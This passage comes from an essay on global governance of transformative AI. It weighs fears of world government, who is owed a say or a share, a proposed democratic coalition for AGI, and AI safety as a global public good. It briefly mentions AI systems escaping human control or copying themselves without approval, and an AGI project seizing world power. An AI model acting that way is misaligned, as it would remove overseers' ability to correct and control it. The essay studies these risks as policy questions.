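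History gives some support to the first step, since dictators have often taken power during crises. But fear was not enough to create a world government after 1945, when the danger of nuclear war was new and many prominent scientists were calling for such a government.

Thiel goes further and says that people should worry much more about a world state than about Armageddon, because nobody is worried about a world state. Neglect may be a reason to give a danger more attention, but it does not make the danger more likely. People have not neglected this danger, either. Fear of world despotism has been the standard objection to world government since Kant, and Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that Bostrom, one of Thiel's "legionnaires", had asked him for the chapter on totalitarianism.

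Thiel's third possibility is vague. He does not want to end world trade or halt technology, since he thinks a society without growth would become nastier and more autocratic. He wants sceptics of free trade to negotiate trade treaties, so that someone holds out for good terms. But he does not explain how one country could stop a reckless AI project in another.

Thiel's critics often point to his investments. Lichtenberg notes that the regulators Thiel warns about would constrain his own businesses, and calls the convenience "too perfect to ignore". This is a good reason to check Thiel's facts and consider what he may have left out, but it does not show that his argument is wrong. Somin and Caplan make much the same argument without his investments. Thiel's motives may also be more complicated, since Gizmodo reported that he had once funded the AI doomsayer he now attacks. Palantir's surveillance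 software is more awkward for him, because if mass surveillance could make a world tyranny possible, his own company is helping to develop the means. That would make him inconsistent, but it would not reduce the danger he describes.

### An agency with one task

Suppose a global agency did nothing except limit the training of the largest AI models. An engineer could not escape its rule by emigrating, but she could still choose between countries based on their taxes, schools or freedom of speech. National governments would keep their armies and courts. Free countries could still shelter dissidents and show people elsewhere a better way to live. So Caplan's argument about rivals hardly applies to such an agency, as long as its powers stay narrow.

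Somin accepts some international rules, and praises the World Trade Organization and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that reduced damage to the ozone layer. He thinks a few major powers can solve most global problems by agreement, because each is so large that the agreement would collapse if it cheated, leaving it nothing to free-ride on. This is plausible when cheating merely saves money, but less so for AI, because a government might cheat to gain a decisive lead and would not mind the agreement collapsing once it had one. Somin admits that world government could turn out to be the only solution to some grave danger, though he would want strong evidence before believing it.

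Whether an agency would have to monitor every keystroke depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system. If building one requires an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch a limited number of buildings and leave everyone else alone. If a home computer is enough, Thiel is right about the surveillance. The computing power required could also fall as programmers find more efficient methods, and the agency would then have to watch smaller and smaller computers.

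### Do narrow powers grow?

Caplan expects bodies with narrow powers to expand. His main example is the European Economic Community, which began with trade and became the European Union. He also argues that a global environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals would end up making many of the decisions national governments now make, because environmental rules affect most of the economy. Somin adds that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, especially during crises. He thinks a body that was never called a government might be even more dangerous, because voters would be slower to notice that it had become one.

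There are counterexamples. The Universal Postal Union has coordinated international mail since 1874 without trying to govern anyone. The Montreal Protocol was expanded in 2016 to cover greenhouse gases that had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals, but the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The European case is also weaker than it looks, because the founders announced in 1957 that they wanted an "ever closer union", their successors extended its powers through treaties that every member ratified, and Britain was able to leave.

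These examples suggest that a narrow body can expand more easily if it has its own taxes, its own armed force and final authority to interpret its mandate. Federal governments have had all three, or nearly so. A body without them usually needs its members' consent to grow. A few chosen examples cannot show how often narrow bodies expand.

States could therefore deny an AI agency these powers, let its mandate expire unless they renewed it, and keep the right to withdraw. But the right to withdraw would leave the agency with the least control over the government most determined to break its rules. North Korea, for example, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later.

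### Tyranny at home

National governments have already done much of what opponents of world government fear. Caplan cites estimates that Mao's China killed about 65 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and the Soviet Union 20 million. These killings happened in a world of many states. Foreign armies stopped Hitler only after he had conquered much of Europe, and no foreign power stopped Mao. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) replied to a speaker who had called the risks of government "quite severe" that anarchy has risks too.

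Caplan and Somin can reply that national tyrannies tend to end. Suppose a free country has a probability *b* of becoming a tyranny each year, and a tyranny has a probability *r* of becoming free. In the long run, the country will be a tyranny *b*/(*b* + *r*) of the time. If, for illustration, *b* is 1 per cent and *r* is 3 per cent, that is a quarter of the time. If a world state had the same *b*, but the lack of free neighbours reduced *r* to 0.1 per cent, it would be a tyranny about 91 per cent of the time. To bring this down to a quarter, its constitution would have to make *b* thirty times smaller.

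A defender of the world state has to believe that good institutions could reduce *b* that much, or that *r* would not fall so far. There is some historical evidence about *b*, but very little about *r* in a world without outsiders.

A global body with limited powers might even raise *r* inside countries, for example by giving persecuted people somewhere to appeal. If somebody corrupt took over a limited AI agency, national governments could still cut off its money or refuse to enforce its orders. They might not be able to if the agency also had the most capable AI systems.

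## Who is owed a say and a share in transformative AI

Someone can share Somin's and Caplan's fear of a world state and still think AI developers owe something to people abroad. Suppose a company in California plans to train a model far more capable than any existing one. A woman in Lagos might demand that the company not endanger her life. She might also want some of the benefits, or a vote on whether the company may go ahead. The company could meet any one of these claims without meeting the others. It could take every precaution and keep all the profits, or pay everyone on Earth a yearly dividend without consulting them. It could also give everyone a vote and still endanger them, if most people voted for a reckless plan.

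Protecting people from dangerous AI would require inspectors with the power to stop a project, but voters would not have to elect them. Sharing the benefits would require something like a tax and a fund, with no authority over laboratories. Only the claim to a say in decisions about AI leads directly to an assembly or council that represents people everywhere. Someone who thinks an AI company owes foreigners only protection therefore has much less reason to want a world government.

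Giving people a share of AI's benefits or a vote on its development does not cancel their other claims. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is then eight million. A dividend would not compensate the dead, and it is not obvious that a 60 per cent vote in favour would entitle the majority to risk the lives of the other 40 per cent.

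In *The case for global governance of AI* (2024), the philosopher Coeckelbergh argues that national rules protect only people lucky enough to live under them. European AI law, for example, may protect someone in Belgium but not someone in Kenya. He concludes that justice requires a global framework whether or not AGI is possible. Held's tests would limit that framework to harms that Kenya could not deal with through its own laws.

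### Everyone affected, or everyone who must obey

Political theorists have two main rules for deciding who should have a say. Under the all-affected rule, a version of which Pogge defends, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Under the all-subjected rule, everyone who must obey the authority making the decision should have a say.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the first rule with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Foreigners have no lawful way to influence him, so one country sends soldiers. The company in California is in a similar position. Its model might cure the woman in Lagos of a disease, put her out of work or kill her. The same is true of nearly everyone else, so under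 the all-affected rule nearly everyone has a claim to a say.

Under the all-subjected rule, very few foreigners have a claim to a say. Americans have one because the company operates under their laws. The woman in Lagos does not, since neither the company nor the American government gives her orders. American export controls bind some foreign firms that use American technology, so a few people abroad might have a limited claim. If states created a global authority to license large training runs, everyone bound by its rules would gain a claim to a say in it.

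The all-subjected rule therefore lets a powerful country avoid sharing decisions by refusing to create a common authority. The rule can also give people a vote too late. If the first AGI project became a world government in practice, as some writers expect, everyone would be subject to it and could claim a vote, but only after the most important decision, whether to build the system at all, had been made.

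Defenders of the all-subjected rule can reply that people do not need a vote on everything that might harm them. If a factory poisons a river, the farmers downstream need a court that can stop it and make it compensate them, not votes at the shareholders' meeting. This is a good reply when people agree on what counts as harm and a court can repair the damage, but it is less convincing for transformative AI. A cancer patient might accept a small risk of catastrophe for faster medical progress, while a healthy person might refuse. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone, and it is hard to see why only Americans' attitudes to risk should count.

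Robert Dahl thought the all-affected rule was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he saw that it could have absurd results. A Latin American friend once told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. The rule is also circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Nobody can therefore list the voters beforehand. Robert Goodin's solution is to include everyone any possible outcome might affect, which would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

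That seems excessive for a decision about school meals in Ohio, but it makes little difference for transformative AI, because even the likely outcomes affect nearly everyone. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that democracy in an ideal world would not limit who may vote but would still limit what they may vote about. A world majority could perhaps decide whether to permit a training run, but not whether to take the vote away from everyone who opposed it.

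### How much of a say

If people should have influence over decisions because those decisions affect them, people with more at stake might deserve more influence. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss several ways of weighting votes. One makes a person's vote on each decision proportional to how much that decision affects her compared with other people. Another, proposed by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power and lets each person divide it among decisions. A translator in Manila might then use most of her voting power on decisions about automation and hardly any on decisions about fishing.

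For a risk of human extinction, the two schemes would probably come close to one person, one vote, since everyone's life is at stake. They would differ more on automation. Proportional voting would need an official to measure what each person stood to lose, and companies and governments would fight over the measurements. The other scheme lets people judge their own stakes, but it rewards those who know which votes will be close.

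People can have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence by speaking in a council, joining a protest or belonging to a union, and that the law can oblige decision-makers to consider how their choices affect others. The company might have to publish its safety tests, hear objections from abroad and answer them in writing. This is like the hearing that Cohen and Sabel would give the textile workers, and it could operate under a treaty. But if the company could read the objections and carry on regardless, the woman in Lagos would have little control over a risk to her life.

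### Who may speak for everyone else

Companies sometimes offer to consult the public themselves. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, doubt that this can make global governance more democratic. They distinguish "democratic agents", which make decisions for people who have authorised them, from "agents of democracy", which only promote values such as openness and accountability. The European Parliament is a democratic agent because citizens elect it. States have also authorised the International Committee of the Red Cross, through the Geneva Conventions, to monitor compliance with the laws of war. Nobody has authorised an AI company to decide for humanity, and publishing information or consulting the public does not change that.

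This argument is persuasive even for a company that follows the public's advice, because the company could stop at any time. Government authorisation helps only partly. If Congress licensed the company, it would be acting for Americans and not for Nigerians.

Erman and Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, had earlier set three requirements for any account of democratic and fair global AI governance.

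1. It should consider democratic values, the bodies that make decisions and the way they make them together. Openness, for instance, is worth less if people can read a company's rules but cannot change them.
2. It should treat fairness as a matter of how the benefits and burdens of transformative AI fall on people, as well as how AI systems treat individuals. A hiring program may judge every applicant without bias in a country where AI has removed most of the jobs.
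3. It should cover basic institutions, such as those for tax, trade and employment, and not only rules about AI technology.

These are tests for a theory and do not determine who should govern AI. The third matters most for the choice of institution. If a just distribution of AI's gains depends on tax and trade law, an agency that only inspects laboratories cannot bring it about. Giving the same agency power over tax and trade would make it much closer to a world government. States could instead divide the work among existing bodies, but they would then face the coordination problems that Koenig-Archibugi describes.

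*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) sets out a research agenda organised around a similar distinction. It takes justice to be about who owes what to whom, and democracy to be about who has political power over whom. Each ideal can apply to procedures or to outcomes, which gives four kinds of question.

| | Procedure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Does a parole program treat similar prisoners alike? | Who profits from automation, and who loses a job? |
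| Democracy | Did the people whom the rules affect have a say in making them? | Can people hold the rule-makers to account? |

Tallberg and colleagues think researchers have paid too little attention to just outcomes and democratic procedures, which roughly correspond to the claims to a share and a say. By a Council of Europe count, international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities launched 154. No central institution coordinates these initiatives, and private companies and standard-setting bodies have prominent roles. The large number of initiatives is therefore poor evidence that the people affected have much influence.

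Good rules might also come from a body with no right to make them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) complain that a focus on good results hides the question of who has the right to decide.

### Where the gains go

New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* (2023) reported that developers in the United States had built half of the world's nearly 300 large language models, and developers in China another 40 per cent. The two countries have a little over a fifth of the world's people. It also cited a McKinsey projection that rich countries could receive up to five times the net economic benefit of poorer ones by 2030. The model count is now old and gave small models the same weight as leading ones, so it is weak evidence of who controls the most capable systems.

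People can gain from AI models built in other countries. A farmer in Malawi who gets good medical advice from an American chatbot benefits without owning any part of it, but her access depends on the company's prices and its willingness to keep serving her. The profits and taxes go mostly to owners and governments in the countries where the companies are based.

New America wanted developing countries to have an equal seat in negotiations, access to advanced models, and money for computing power and data. It also wanted an international body that could hear complaints against AI companies and provide redress. Only the equal seat gives these countries a say, because rich countries could provide the rest and still make every important decision themselves.

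Some claims to a share do not depend on a common government. Workers in poorer countries label data and moderate content for AI companies, often for low wages, and could demand better pay because they contributed to the product. People a company endangers could demand part of the profit because they bear part of the risk. Nagel might accept the workers' claim as a matter of fair dealing without accepting that everyone should have an equal share. A claim to an equal share would need a further argument, such as Beitz and Pogge's point that nobody earns their country of birth.

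### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, would give most of humanity a share and protection but no formal say. It starts from the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government in practice. In that case, they argue, it would be better for a coalition of democratic countries to run the project than for a company, a single government or all countries together. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly and do not claim that the plan is best all things considered.

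Members would have fixed, weighted votes. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. With one vote per person, a country might seize control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Fixed weights prevent this but could become very unfair as populations change. The arrangement would therefore be temporary, and members would be bound to renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once were.

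MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons for excluding most countries. The first is that the United States would have to give up a great deal of power in a global democracy. If other countries insisted on one, it might build AGI alone, which could end in autocracy. This may give negotiators a good reason to accept the exclusion, but it does not show that the exclusion is just, because the risk would come from the United States' own refusal to share power.

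### The survey

Their most controversial reason is that a global democracy might be more likely to become authoritarian. They cite a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a footnoted version of the note, lists these countries as the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

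The countries match those in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, but the 64 per cent does not appear in Pew's results. Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31 per cent across the 24 countries, ranging from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. The two figures in the note look like averages weighted by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it would account for more than half of the 64 per cent. Without India, the average would fall to about 50 per cent.

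Weighting by population is a reasonable way to estimate how a world electorate would vote, but the result then depends heavily on one country, and the survey left out China. The answers are also hard to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) shows that 79 per cent of Indians called representative democracy a good way to govern, so well over half must have approved of both democracy and some form of authoritarian rule. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, no more than 1 per cent in any country suggested replacing it with a nondemocratic system.

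Pew asked about governing the respondent's own country, so the survey gives only limited support to MacAskill and Hadshar's worry. An Indian who wants a strong Indian leader might strongly object to an American or Chinese leader with power over India. Still, voters who care little about courts at home might also tolerate a world executive that ignored the courts.

Public opinion also does not reliably predict what governments do. Only 26 per cent of Americans approved of rule by a strong leader, yet *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, records that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy*. The United States would therefore still qualify for the coalition, but its membership is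 less reassuring than it once was.

This matters because MacAskill and Hadshar rely on members to restrain one another. In their simplified model, each leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would have to agree, and their inclinations are independent, the chance that all four want this is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. But a related Forethought proposal would let the United States make the day-to-day decisions and give other countries influence over only a few decisions. If an American president could take control without the others, the chance would return to 20 per cent. In the same model, admitting India or Brazil would lower the chance further, provided that their consent was also required.

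### Eight orders of magnitude

The remaining reason is that including everyone would add little. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion is a gain of only one. In effect, they measure representation by the logarithm of the number of people represented:

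log₁₀(100,000,000) − log₁₀(1) = 8

The eight likely members have about 750 million people. Expanding from 750 million people to eight billion adds log₁₀(8,000/750), or about 1.03, on a logarithmic scale. But in number of people, the first step adds about 100 million and the second adds more than seven billion.

A logarithm cannot measure people's claims to a say if those claims have equal weight. On a logarithmic scale, including the thousandth person counts about a thousand times as much as including the millionth. The order in which people are included is also arbitrary. If the coalition had begun with Nigeria, India and Brazil, including Canadians and Germans would have added little.

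MacAskill and Hadshar can reply that they are measuring moral diversity, not the worth of anyone's claim. They want decision-makers with many different moral views, so that at least some are thoughtful and the sides can compromise. Each additional person probably brings fewer new views than the last. Hale and Koenig-Archibugi found that Americans disagreed about traditional morality more than humanity as a whole did, which also suggests that a few countries could contain much of the world's moral disagreement.

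But if diversity is the aim, the number of people is a poor measure of it. A thousand people chosen at random from the whole world might hold a wider range of views than 750 million people in eight rich countries. People who share moral views can also have different interests. A call-centre worker in Manila may agree with a Canadian about right and wrong and still need somebody to object when the coalition automates her job.

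They add that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent. This is a serious gap in both arrangements, but it does not weaken the claim of the woman in Lagos, who could vote if the coalition let her.

Someone who gives every person equal weight could accept or reject this reason, depending on what she weighs equally. If she cares equally about everyone's interests, she could support the coalition if it would serve those interests better than a global democracy would. If she thinks everyone has an equal claim to take part in decisions, she could accept the coalition only as a second best and would have to count the exclusion of more than seven billion people as a wrong. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) similarly argues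 that who should have a say over AI depends on why we value democracy.

The promise to renegotiate makes the coalition easier to accept as a second-best option. Its members could strengthen the promise by setting a date for admitting other countries and by giving outsiders a vote on any extension. But if only the coalition had superintelligence by then, outsiders would have no obvious way to make it keep its promise.

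## Whether AI safety is a public good that only a global authority can supply

Countries outside the coalition that MacAskill and Hadshar describe would have little control over it, but they would still benefit if it avoided a disastrous accident. This makes protection from AI disasters look like a global public good. Such a good benefits people in all countries, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. The eradication of smallpox is a standard example.

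In September 2024, leading AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and urged states to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Gardels reprinted their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines at length how well the idea fits, and distinguishes safety itself from the tools that provide it. A company can keep a testing method secret, but it cannot stop foreigners from benefiting if the method prevents a disaster.

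Held's tests imply that much of AI safety is not a global matter. The case for a global authority rests on dangers that cross borders, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone make a virus.

### Why each state leaves it to the others

Suppose there are ten states, and each can pay 1 for a unit of safety, perhaps a team of inspectors for its own laboratories. Each unit is worth 0.3 to every state. A state that pays alone spends 1 and gets back 0.3, so it loses 0.7. But the ten states together receive 10 × 0.3 = 3, a net gain of 2.

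If all ten pay, each receives 3 for a payment of 1 and is better off by 2. If one of them then stops paying, it still receives 2.7. Economists call such a state a free rider. A state is 0.7 better off if it does not pay, whatever the others do. When every state reasons like this, nobody pays and they all receive nothing.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, derived a similar result for climate change. A government that considers only its own country counts only the part of the damage that falls at home. With ten equal countries, each counts a tenth of the damage, and in his simple model each cuts its emissions by only 10 per cent of the amount that would be best for the world. For countries of different sizes, the figure is the sum of their squared shares of world output:

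θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²

For the world's actual economies this comes to about 12 per cent.

AI may differ from climate change because a single disaster could destroy the country that caused it. If a unit of safety were worth 1.2 to the United States alone, the United States would pay for it even if it cared nothing for foreigners and nobody else contributed. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes be such members in AI safety. They would still tend to provide less safety than would be best for everyone, and they might provide very little if they underestimated the danger or thought caution would let a rival get ahead.

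### Making free riders pay

A penalty for refusing to pay can make paying a state's best choice. If the penalty is 0.8, a state loses 0.8 by refusing and a net 0.7 by paying, so it pays. Any penalty above 0.7 has this effect. A world government could impose the penalty as a fine, but the calculation is the same whoever imposes it.

Nordhaus explains why states struggle to supply global public goods. Under the system usually traced to the Treaty of Westphalia of 1648, international law can bind a state only with its consent, so even a large majority has no lawful way to make a free rider contribute. He calls this the Westphalian dilemma. In a version for general readers, *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology, he adds that international law must come to terms with sovereign nations' inability to deal with critical global public goods. He proposes a club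 of states rather than a world government.

The members of a club share the cost of something that benefits them all, and they can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. In William Nordhaus's climate club, members keep the price of carbon above an agreed level and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The Venice scientists suggested a similar approach for AI, in which access to markets would depend on compliance with global standards.

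Without penalties, a voluntary treaty is likely to stay small. Four of the ten states could agree to contribute as long as all four did, and each would receive 1.2 for contributing 1. If one left, the other three would receive only 0.9 each, so they would stop too, and the state that left would be worse off. But a fifth member could leave and still benefit, because the remaining four would still gain by continuing. The treaty would therefore provide four units instead of ten. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox. In his model, ten equal countries would form five pairs and achieve about a fifth of the best level.

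Now suppose each member of the club imposes a tariff that costs an outsider 0.2. Four members' tariffs together cost an outsider 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 it saves by staying out, so a fifth state joins. Each new member adds another tariff on the states still outside, so they keep joining until all ten are members.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a simulation with 15 regions. At a carbon price of 25 dollars a ton, tariffs of 2 per cent were enough to bring in every region. At 50 dollars, tariffs of 5 per cent achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible benefit. At 100 dollars, the club did hardly better than countries acting separately, even with a tariff of 10 per cent, the highest he tried. Trade penalties seem to work when members' obligations are a small burden compared with the trade at stake. Inspections of AI laboratories might be a small enough burden, but giving up a system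 that a government expects to make it the world's strongest power probably would not be.

Outsiders may also retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that Nordhaus assumes they will not. If they do, and their tariffs also cost 0.2 each, a state that joins the club of four loses 1.7, with 0.7 from paying and 1.0 from the tariffs of the five remaining outsiders. It loses only 0.8 if it stays out. The penalties keep members from leaving only if the club starts with at least eight. With eight, each member loses 1.1 by staying and 1.4 by leaving.

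The drafters can deal with this by writing a treaty that takes effect only once enough states have joined, as the Montreal Protocol did. In laboratory games, Barrett and Dannenberg compared letting any one player start a trade link with requiring a large enough majority. Groups tried a link more often when one player could start it, but they coordinated less successfully and did worse overall than groups that needed a majority.

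A club may therefore solve the free-rider problem without a world government. But it does much less to satisfy people's claim to a say, because outsiders have no vote on the rules that the tariffs push them to accept.

### Whose effort counts

The ten-state example assumes that every unit of safety adds the same amount. Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, showed that global public goods differ in this respect and give states different incentives. If *x*ᵢ is the effort that state *i* makes, the amount of the good depends on one of the following:

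- total effort: *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- the single best effort: the largest *x*ᵢ
- the weakest member: the smallest *x*ᵢ

Slowing climate change depends on total effort. Large emitters have to contribute, but Monaco could do nothing and the total would barely change. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one successful mission protects everyone. A state that could do it alone would have good reason to, although it might first wait to see whether another state would pay. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest effort, since the virus can spread again from the last country that has it.

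Barrett also discusses goods that need only a common standard, such as international time. They require little enforcement, because a country that chose its own system of time zones would mostly inconvenience itself.

Some dangers from AI depend heavily on the weakest member. If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a disastrous lapse, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

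or about 40 per cent. To reduce it to 5 per cent, each developer would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.5 per cent. Real risks would not be independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety method, they would tend to fail together, which would make the chance of at least one failure lower than 40 per cent.

Careful developers can do little to offset the risk from a careless one. If nine developers each have a 1 per cent risk of a lapse and a tenth has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one lapse is about 27 per cent. Eliminating the risk from all nine would reduce that chance to 20 per cent, while making the tenth as careful as the others would reduce it to just under 10 per cent.

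The tenth developer may need help more than punishment, for example engineers to fix weak computer security. Similarly, a country that fails to eradicate polio may be poor or at war, and other countries then have a selfish reason to help it. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, notes that weakest-member goods give every nation a reason to support the stability of the others.

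### What needs compulsion

Blomquist and colleagues treat a breakthrough in AI safety research as a best-effort good, and basic monitoring wherever people develop or use AI as a weakest-member good. Common safety standards need wide participation, because developers might otherwise move to countries with looser rules. The table extends this classification to five AI goods.

| AI good | Depends mostly on | Main obstacle | Need for compulsion |
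|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The best effort | Each state waits for others to pay | Low |
| Shared testing methods | A common standard | States have to agree on one | Low for writing the tests, higher for using them |
| Warnings about incidents | Total effort | Companies fear embarrassment and lawsuits | Moderate, mostly within states |
| Secure model weights | The weakest member | Some developers lack skill, money or care | Moderate |
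| Restraint in building dangerous systems | The weakest member | Whoever breaks the agreement may gain an advantage | High |

Rivals sometimes share safety research voluntarily. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe how the United States shared with the Soviet Union, in the early 1960s, basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing other secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety. Funding safety research is harder than sharing it. The Venice scientists wanted independent safety research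 funds to grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development, and states would be unlikely to give that much without agreeing who pays what.

Bucknall and colleagues think that common protocols, and methods for checking whether others keep an agreement, may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Joint tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons are riskier, since they could reveal what each side knows about such weapons. Even when a test exists, a company may avoid using it if a bad result would delay a product. Each state can deal with that under its own law, and it can also require companies to report incidents and then pass the warnings on.

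A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief needs only one badly protected copy, so security depends on the developer with the weakest protection. But companies already have a commercial reason to protect their weights, and a state may want to protect military secrets. Other states mostly need to worry about developers that cannot secure their weights or that choose to publish them.

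One country can cause either polio eradication or restraint in building dangerous AI to fail. A country has more reason to eliminate polio once nearly every other country has done so, but it may have more reason to keep building a dangerous AI system once nearly every other country has stopped, because it could be the only one to have the system. Of the five goods, restraint therefore has by far the strongest case for compulsion.

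### Lessons from nuclear safety, climate and health

The 2025 report on AI safety as a public good, written by sixteen people working in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, recommends further research but does not endorse any particular policy. One of its lessons is that international safety rules often begin as national ones. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators improved their own rules, which later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed similarly. This is encouraging only if people can count on surviving the first serious accident and learning from it.

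Climate negotiations showed that poorer countries may see a global safety rule as a way to keep them poor. The United Nations climate convention therefore gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under a similar principle for AI, Kenya might receive help with basic monitoring while the United States accepted strict limits on its largest projects. But Barrett says the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, failed partly because it limited the emissions of only 38 rich countries and let more than 150 others free ride. Exempting poorer countries from AI limits would do less harm only as long as they had no advanced projects.

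In global health, a country that cannot detect an outbreak endangers every other country, so richer countries gain by paying for disease monitoring abroad. But the COVID-19 pandemic showed that people can distribute a vaccine very unequally even when they agree that it benefits everyone. Some critics therefore complain that those who frame such problems in terms of public goods treat injustice as a market failure and ignore who gets access. The complaint applies to AI too, because people can be protected from its dangers and still have no share in its benefits.

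Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling safety a public good weakens accountability. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may seem no more responsible than anyone else. The ten-state example has the same fault because it treats every state alike and expects the same kind of contribution from each, though most countries have no project that could endanger the world. A reckless developer should pay for its own safety measures rather than be paid by its neighbours to adopt them.

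### When safety work speeds up a race

Some safety work also makes AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They think shutdown mechanisms, testing protocols and incident response plans can be developed without making systems much more powerful. Research on making advanced systems more reliable, or getting them to follow human intentions, is harder to separate from general progress. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. This makes models both safer in some ways and more useful.

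Better safety methods could increase the total risk. Suppose a new method reduces each developer's chance of a disastrous lapse from 5 to 3 per cent, and the lower risk encourages ten more developers to join the original ten. The chance of at least one lapse rises from about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) to about 46 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁰). Sharing test results could also increase the risk if two rivals learned that they were nearly level, since each might then skip precautions to win.

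*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simple race game were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that free riding is only part of the problem. In the ten-state example, whatever the others do, a state saves 0.7 by not paying. In a race, however, one side's recklessness gives the other a new reason to be reckless, and visible restraint might encourage the other side to hold back too.

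Safety research can still be a good investment, but funding more of it is no substitute for limits on dangerous projects. It also follows that states may reasonably share some methods and keep others secret.

### Disagreement about what is safe

The public-goods argument depends on everyone wanting the good. Suppose instead that five of the ten states value a unit of "safety" at 0.3 each, while the other five value it at −0.2 each because they think it does harm. Perhaps it delays medicines they need, or stops their governments from controlling what chatbots tell people. One unit then produces a net benefit of 5 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.2 = 0.5 at a cost of 1, so the world is worse off. A penalty of 0.8 might still persuade some states to pay for it.

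According to Anomaly, Barrett overlooks this problem when he calls a worldwide ban on genetic enhancement a global public good. Many people have no informed opinion about genetic enhancement, and future research might remove the dangers that Barrett cites. Anomaly warns against confusing what people collectively want with what they ought to want according to a moral theory. The term "AI safety" makes the same confusion easy, because people use it for everything from preventing extinction to removing offensive answers.

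*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the slogan "People-Centered and AI for Good" as a broad basis for consensus. Almost any government could accept that slogan and still disagree with others about every practical rule. The scientists who later gathered in Venice did better at an earlier meeting, where they named specific things AI systems must not do, such as copying themselves without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

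Governments that fear the same disaster may disagree about how likely it is. A government that puts the chance at one in a million will give up much less to prevent it than a government that puts it at one in ten. Its refusal to contribute may look like free riding, but better evidence could change its mind, while a tariff would only make it resentful. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI guide and coordinate efforts to explain the science worldwide. This would not require the power to compel anyone.

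### Overlapping authorities

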